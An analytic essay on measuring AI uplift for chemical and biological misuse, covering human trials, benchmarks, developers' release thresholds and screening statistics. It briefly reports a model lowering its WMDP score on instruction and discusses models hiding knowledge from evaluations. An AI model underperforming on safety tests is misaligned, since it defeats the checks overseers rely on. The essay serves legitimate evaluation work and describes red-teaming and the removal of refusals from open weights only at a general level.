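This design separates two ways of using a model. Someone without a plan needs the model to supply the parts of one, while someone with a draft gives the model cues and needs it to find mistakes and gaps. The model's effects differed between these uses. In the chemical scenario, it improved the practical side of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, but not their science. In at least one scenario, it had significant effects in opposite directions on new and existing plans. The results for revision are less reliable because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day.

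Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. In every scenario, experts judged some of the model's instruction to be at least expert-level, at rates from 19% (biological) to 69% (chemical). The radiological rate was 68%, almost the same as the chemical rate, even though the chemical scenario showed no material uplift. The quality of the model's instruction was therefore a poor predictor of how much people's plans improved.

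Narrower writing tasks have produced clearer gains. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol in virology. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than success rates, a 10% success rate without a model would correspond to about 34% with one.

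### Computer-based biology tasks

Another way to measure uplift is to give people the same exams that researchers give to models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several leading models. Another 47 people, who could program, usually did a single longer computing task each, under one of the same two conditions.

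People with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. On the VCT, novices averaged 5% with the internet and 28% with models. The table compares novices who had models against the models alone and against experts who had only the internet. The VCT figure for a model alone is o3's earlier score, and o3 was one of the models the novices could use.

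| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 44% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% | 33% |

On two of these three tests, the novices would have scored higher if they had submitted a good model's answers unchanged. An exam question contains an expert's cue, and these questions also list the possible answers, so the novices mainly had to decide what to believe. Many judged poorly. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

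In one task, participants received the scientific paper on which the task was based. Those without models scored 58% and those with models 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned the task from a search for information into reading comprehension. If so, models help with such tasks mainly by finding the right material, and they add little for someone who already has it. This result is weaker than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

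On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The difference may mean that conversing with a model produces better answers than asking it once, but a few participants had found questions from the exam posted online.

The main result depends heavily on ten people, and some participants had experience in testing language models, so typical novices might gain less. Most of the exams also supplied both the question and the answer options, which a novice would otherwise have to work out alone.

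### Laboratory trials

Trials in real laboratories remove that help, but they are slow and expensive, and the early ones were very small. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift from Claude, partly because everyone did surprisingly well on the fairly basic procedures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time.

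When participants got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance, sometimes by helping them write another prompt, and they could try again. One more person in each group then succeeded. In preparatory sessions, volunteers had often received instructions from a different version of ChatGPT to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Anyone standing in front of the machine can recognize that mistake, but most errors in a protocol are harder to see.

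In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site led the largest laboratory trial so far. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

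The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. Even if models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of people with models and 12% of those without them to finish.

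Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that people with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

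In an essay for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers notes that its results contrast strikingly with exam results. Throughout the trial, participants could use o3, which had already beaten most virologists on the VCT. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and judge the replies, whereas novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants' views fit this explanation. Those with models thought them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

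Participants who exchanged more text with the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, however, novices who consulted a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows cause and effect, since people may consult a model more because they are engaged or because they are stuck.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

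*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the low completion rates were only partly explained by novices lacking the manual skill to use good advice from the models. The reanalysis drew on participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them.

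Sixty of the 77 people with models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many requested several pieces, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, 33 were using the right pieces, 29 of those were also using the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56). That rate might be lower for people who didn't choose correctly, because those who did may also have been more skilful.

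These results are a real example of the multi-step calculation. The shares passing each stage were 78%, 55%, 88% and 41%, which multiply to about 16% of the original group. The stage that 55% passed took place entirely on a computer, where a model should have been most useful, but models often gave wrong advice and the participants did not catch it.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the older models' mistakes. When a model can answer vague prompts well, users have less need for the expertise to ask precise questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but nobody can tell from old transcripts how much more, because better advice would also have changed what participants did next.

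METR gives other reasons why a trial may understate how much a model can help people. Participants may be slow to learn how to use it, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Ho and Berg add that a real attempt could last longer than a trial and involve more determined people. They also note that a trial can overstate the danger if its tasks are too simple or if it supplies equipment that someone misusing the model would have to obtain.

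### Hands-on skill, materials and facilities

Some skeptics argue that the main obstacle to building a biological weapon is *tacit knowledge*, rather than knowledge that can be written down. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find difficult to put into words and usually pick up through practice. A person can read exactly how to knead bread and still not know how the dough should feel. Ho and Berg describe a related objection, that virology laboratories are expensive to equip and run, and hard to acquire without attracting attention. If these limits matter most, even perfect recall by a model would add little to the risk.

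Forecasters seem to give this argument some weight. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. A doubling rather than a fivefold increase would make sense if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles.

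Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term covers very different kinds of knowledge. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgment that people could write down but rarely do. A model can learn this if anyone has explained it in text, and the VCT was designed to test it. Other tacit knowledge is bodily, like the feel of dough, and some exists only in the coordinated work of a group. Jia and colleagues also argue that some tacit knowledge is much harder to acquire than the rest. A novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks but may need years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

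People who think laboratory skill is a weak barrier point to the many students and amateurs who learn it, but most students have teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence. Basic skill therefore looks like a weaker barrier than skeptics of the risk suggest, but the trial provides little evidence about materials and facilities, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory.

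Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. The person making a request needs less practical expertise, but people built the laboratory, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. The laboratory's demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells.

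Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to suitable facilities. Many of these people presumably also have the training to ask precise questions and reject bad answers. In a 2026 planning trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs scored significantly higher with a model than with the internet alone (0.64 against 0.37), though graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The large laboratory trial tested only novices. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but expects these to be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

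## Which test should decide whether a model is released

The largest AI developers publish policies that name levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. The levels describe what people could do with a model, so no exam score corresponds to them directly. Developers have to use exams, written tasks, trials and expert opinion to judge whether a model has reached a level.

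### How developers decide now

Anthropic defines two levels of model capability for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

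Anthropic used different evidence for each level in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. For CB-1, it relied on three automated tests, each with a score it would consider notable. On the VCT, that score was the experts' average of 22.1%, and the model got 58%. On two long tasks that required a complete plan, the notable score was 80%, and the model got 81% and 87%. The model scored well below the notable score on the last test, which Anthropic intends to drop because it doubts that the grading reflects real success. Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

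This decision follows rule-out reasoning, in which a developer assumes that a capability may be present until testing gives good evidence that it is absent. A *rule-out test* is one that provides such evidence if the model fails it. OpenAI reasoned in the same way when it applied its safeguards for biological risk to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" of the danger. In 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in a new model.

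For CB-2, Anthropic gave much more weight to people's judgment. Mythos 5.1 passed the notable score on both automated tests, which used unpublished biological data. On one, which involved designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 people from the top of the US job market. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because of *red-teaming*, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for help at the level of a world-leading expert.

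The red-teamers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, overstated its plans' chances of success and made mistakes that only someone who knew the field would catch. It also tended to follow the user's framing, so it gave poor answers when the question was poorly framed. An exam is unlikely to reveal this fault, because an expert has already written a good question.

Anthropic reached the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card on an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write a research plan. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed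 it, and doubts that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance. Stating that result would also make decisions easier to compare over time, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold itself.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy also has two levels. A model with High biological capability could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and a model with Critical capability could enable experts to develop dangerous new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of evaluations for each level. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. The card also includes exploratory tests that resemble research more than an exam. Turner describes one in which the model has to invent a method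 for a prediction problem in biology and is graded separately on accuracy and novelty, and another in which it runs a simulated laboratory.

One of OpenAI's two conditions for rating a model Critical in cybersecurity describes something like free recall. A model meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given "only a high level desired goal". Pointed questions, with or without answer options, cannot show whether a model can do this.

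Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added lower levels, which are meant to start a proportionate response when a risk becomes significant but not yet critical (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). This makes the release decision less dependent on one cutoff score. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the framework to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, and to three other kinds of risk.

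Meta used a different standard for Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) asks whether the model would add to the risk from models that anyone can already download. Meta compared it with three such models, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, on tests that included the WMDP benchmark. These are some of the results:

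| Test | Format | Code World Model | Three public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | One of four options | 78.1% | 83.2% to 86.4% |
| WMDP, chemistry | One of four options | 64.6% | 65.9% to 76.5% |
| VCT, questions without images | Select every true statement | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% |
| Meta's biology knowledge test | Select every right answer | 28.7% | 35.2% to 42.2% |
| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in procedures) | Written answer | 17.7% | 12.5% to 25.0% |

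Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to increase the risk, and published its weights, the parameters needed to run or alter it. Most of the evidence on biology and chemistry came from tests in which models choose from the answers provided. Code World Model came last on all of those tests in the table. On the written test, it beat two of the three public models, although its lead over one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, was small enough to be chance. One written test is not enough to overturn Meta's conclusion, but the result is a reason to check multiple-choice rankings against more written answers.

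What a score is compared with matters as much as the test's format. Code World Model scored slightly above the experts' average on the VCT questions it answered. Anthropic would call such a score notable, but Meta found it reassuring because public models scored higher.

### What reporting standards ask for

Readers of a system card can't interpret a test score without knowing the test's format. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, asks developers to state the type of question, the scoring method, how they elicited the model's abilities, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Developers should also state what evidence would show that their conclusion was wrong. STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming or trials with people, which provide much of the evidence behind Anthropic's CB-2 decisions.

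In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. None gave full details of elicitation or concrete conditions under which the developer would change its conclusion.

SecureBio also found a case in which the format changed the apparent trend. On OpenAI's version of the VCT, which had one correct option per question, its new model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio required models to select every true statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that virology ability had not improved. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, even though 59% is far from perfect.

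Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to the comparison and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have equalled them on the other three. But the VCT comparison mixed formats, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, does not prescribe a test format either. Its examples of suitable methods range from question-and-answer sets to red-teaming and studies of human uplift. Under the code, developers should draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic misuser could. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, has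 sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, rigorous testing and independent assessors. Such rules can improve whichever test a developer uses, but they don't settle which result should decide whether a model is released.

### Multiple choice as a screen

A cheap test that rarely misses a dangerous model could save evaluators from running expensive tests on every model. Multiple-choice tests suit this purpose because a model that could produce an answer should nearly always be able to choose it from a list. A model that does no better than guessing across a broad set of questions is therefore unlikely to be a useful source of the same knowledge. Clues in the options make a low score harder to get, so they don't weaken this argument.

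Supporters of this approach can accept most criticisms of multiple choice, since they would rely only on low scores. Ho and Berg similarly regard poor results on biological benchmarks in general as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and good results as highly ambiguous.

An invented example shows how much each result is worth. Suppose that 20% of the models in some group are dangerous, and that a screen flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

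| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| Clear | 10 | 320 | 3% |

A clear result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 3%, while a flag raises it only to 28%. The reason is easier to see with odds, which are the chance that a model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe. The starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To update them, an evaluator multiplies by how common the result is among dangerous models relative to safe ones:

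odds after a result = odds before × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | safe)

A clear result multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13. A flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A flag is weak evidence because the test also flags 60% of safe models.

A flag can still justify safeguards. A safeguard is worth adding if it costs less than the harm it would prevent from a dangerous model, multiplied by the chance that the flagged model is dangerous. If that chance is 28%, the safeguard can cost up to 28% of the harm, and if it is 3%, up to 3%. A developer that required proof of danger, say a chance above 50%, would never act on this screen. A developer that acted on any chance above 10% would add safeguards to all 670 models flagged in the 28% case. The burden of proof therefore affects the decision at least as much as the test does.

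The 3% depends on how many models are dangerous to begin with. If 60% were, a model with a clear result from the same screen would still have a 16% chance of being dangerous. As models improve in general, evaluators should start with a higher estimate of that share, and the same clear result should reassure them less.

The main objection is that recognition can fail where recall succeeds. An exam that shows the full question avoids most of the failures seen in people, such as those of Muter's students, but models can fail in other ways. Difficult distractors can mislead small models that would have done better without options. A model can also lose marks for formatting an answer incorrectly. Meta found that two of its four models sometimes formatted their multiple-choice answers improperly, and had to use another model to extract the choices before scoring.

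Deliberate changes to a model are a bigger threat to the screen. Unlearning can disrupt how a model chooses among letters without removing the underlying knowledge, and GPT-6 Astra lowered its WMDP score when told to. Suppose the screen caught only half of the dangerous models in a group that developers had altered this way, and still flagged 60% of the safe ones. A model with a clear result would then have a 24% chance of being dangerous, slightly more than the 20% chance before screening. A low score from an altered model should therefore not count as clear until other question formats and further training have failed to recover the knowledge.

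A harder exam is not necessarily a better screen. Requiring a model to identify every true statement helps distinguish between strong models, as it did with o3 and o1, but it can also give a low score to a model with real but incomplete knowledge, so the screen may clear a model it should have flagged. An evaluator who wants to miss as few dangerous models as possible may prefer ordinary four-option questions with a low threshold for flagging a model, even though this flags more safe models.

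### Written answers as the deciding test

Someone who wants to misuse a model usually needs it to produce an answer, which is what a generative test measures. Written answers also reveal errors that a multiple-choice test can miss. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 gave figures that turned out to be guesses, made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff. A model could select every true statement in a question about a procedure and still make such mistakes when writing the procedure itself.

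A high score on a written-answer test is also better evidence of danger than a high multiple-choice score, because the model could not have got it by eliminating options or guessing from their length. The cost of grading is no longer much of an objection for short answers, though longer ones still need a detailed rubric or an expert.

Low scores on written tests are harder to trust, because a failure of recall may disappear with better elicitation. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, models that thought before answering recalled roughly half of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Better elicitation can also improve results on longer tasks. When Anthropic repeated its RNA design task, it gave each model eight scored reports from earlier attempts, 24 hours instead of two, and twice as many tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Meta got better chemical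 and biological results from Code World Model with a smaller change, leaving out the standing instructions that it used in other tests.

Evaluators also have much less time than people who want to misuse a model, who can keep trying new prompts and tools for as long as it is available. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

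Defenders of generative tests can reply that this is a reason to work harder at elicitation rather than return to multiple choice. Evaluators can let the model think, give it a search tool, draw many answers and use a helpful-only version. If it still fails, that is much better evidence of a real limit than one low score. Anthropic, for example, reports that better prompting and tools reduced some of Mythos 5.1's faults, but that gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Outsiders can't easily judge such a claim, though, when reports leave out the details of elicitation.

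Suppose a developer gives a written test to the 670 models that the screen flagged, and restricts only those that the written test also flags. If this test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and its errors are unrelated to the screen's, it would flag 171 dangerous models and 96 safe ones. A model that both tests flag would then have a 64% chance of being dangerous. Adding the written test would reduce the number of safe models restricted from 480 to 96, but it would miss 19 dangerous models that the screen had caught.

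Allowing the written test to clear models would let more dangerous ones through. The screen cleared 10, and the written test would clear another 19. Each test that can clear a model adds its own misses. The errors are also likely to be related in practice, since a model that hides its knowledge in one format may hide it in another, in which case a second clear result is less reassuring than calculated. A developer could avoid the extra misses by using the written test only to raise concern. A model that scored above the screen's threshold would keep its basic safeguards regardless of its written score, and a high written score would bring stricter ones.

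### Trials and realistic tasks as the deciding test

The best argument for trials is that they directly measure what the thresholds describe. A model meets the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background. A trial measures that help, whereas an exam measures knowledge that might lead to it. Knowledge scores were a poor guide to the result of Active Site's trial. Novices who could use o3 were no more likely than the others to complete the core tasks, although o3 had outscored most virologists on the VCT and a developer relying on that score would have expected a large effect.

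Realistic exercises can also show that a model makes expertise less important, which neither kind of exam can show. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group gave five PhD biologists each a partner skilled in using language models and 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are far too few to estimate the size of the effect, and because every team had the model, the exercise can't show how wide the gap would have been without it.

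The main objections to trials are that they are slow and small. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, far longer than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. It also recruited too few people to rule out a large effect. In that trial, 6.6% of novices without a model finished. If a model doubled this to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. That is about 640 people in total, more than four times as many as Active Site had. A null result from a smaller trial is therefore weak evidence of safety. If release depends on trials, a developer has to say in advance what an inconclusive result means, because inconclusive results will be common.

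Expert red-teaming is faster but has a similar weakness. Only a few people rate each model, and they can disagree completely, as the chemists did about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's experts also mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, and the company suspects that version's faults were worse than the final model's. It says this modestly lowers its confidence in the assessment.

Not every release needs its own trial. Ho and Berg suggest running intensive studies at regular intervals, for example every six months. Between studies, a developer could use cheaper tests to compare each new model with the last one that went through a trial. Anthropic already omits some high-effort studies, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier. The comparison works as long as the cheaper tests can still detect an important improvement. If both models score near the top, equal scores are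 weak evidence that the trial's result still holds.

### When the screen flags nearly every model

The screening example assumed that the test would clear 40% of safe models, but many hazard exams no longer clear any leading model. Ho and Berg report that by mid-2025, apart from the VCT, the common biological benchmarks were largely saturated, and that the best models had already scored above the experts' average on the VCT. Cheaper models have crossed the thresholds too. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

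Suppose the screen now flags 99% of dangerous models and 97% of safe ones. If a model is flagged, the chance that it is dangerous stays at about 20%. A clear result still lowers a model's chance of being dangerous to about 8%, but only 26 models in 1,000 get one. The test can't help anyone choose among the other 974. It may still be useful for small models, or for checking whether unlearning or filtering has had any effect.

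Raising the pass mark doesn't necessarily help. The original mark was low so that a model scoring below it probably lacked the knowledge. If the mark rises to 90%, a developer can't use that argument to release a model that scores 80%, because the model has most of the knowledge. Harder questions are a better solution if they cover knowledge that a dangerous model would need and current models lack. Questions that are hard because they are ambiguous or have disputed answers only make the scores less reliable.

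Once a developer expects every new model to reach the lower threshold, it mainly has to decide which safeguards to use and who may have the model without them. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the required safeguards are already in place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The model's knowledge is the same in both, so Anthropic can't use a knowledge exam to determine whether this arrangement is safe. Its safety depends on whether the safeguards work and whether the company approves the right applicants.

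The harder decision is then whether a model has reached the upper threshold, for which developers have fewer established tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, called the decision that the model had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It has since given Mythos 5 and 5.1 wider safeguards than it gave weaker models, without deciding that either had reached CB-2. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

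A graded response suits evidence this uncertain, because a small change in a score doesn't have to switch every safeguard on or off. But it also gives a developer more room to explain away a bad result. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger makes a release harder. Fixed triggers leave less room to explain results away, but a fixed trigger on a saturated exam would go off every time.

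### Open-weight release

If its tests miss something, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still add filters, block users or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. Other people can also remove the published model's refusals, train it on new material and connect it to new tools. The evaluation therefore has to cover what the model could do after such changes as well as what it can do on the day of release.

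This is a reason to demand a smaller chance that a cleared model is dangerous. In the first screening example, that chance was 3%. To reduce it to 1% while still clearing 40% of safe models, the screen would have to catch about 98.4% of dangerous models instead of 95%. Evaluators would need a very large number of known dangerous models to confirm such a small difference, and they don't have them. In practice, they would have to combine several kinds of test and treat a concerning result on any of them as a reason to delay release.

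Meta's comparison with public models is reasonable because releasing a model that is worse than its rivals at everything a misuser might want gives that person little. Meta also doesn't have to decide what score is dangerous in itself. But the comparison works only if the tests cover the relevant abilities, and Code World Model did better relative to its rivals on the written test than on most of the others. A misuser could also combine models, using one for its knowledge and another for its programming.

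The standard can also loosen over time. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each seem to add nothing while the best public model keeps improving. If every developer accepted a two-point lead because a gap that small could be chance, ten releases could raise the baseline by 20 points without anyone deciding that the increase was acceptable. A fixed threshold alongside the comparison would catch this, provided the test used for it was not already saturated.

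The largest gap in Meta's evaluation is that it did not test the model after further training for misuse. Meta assumed that a misuser would not be an expert in developing language models, and says it intends to explore such training in future evaluations. The assumption is weak for published weights, because one expert can alter a model and share it with people who lack that skill. A stricter test would first train the model further, as a capable misuser might, and then measure what it can write and do with tools. A low multiple-choice score from the original model would not be enough to justify release, particularly if the developer had tried to suppress the knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues found that a little training on unrelated text could bring it back.
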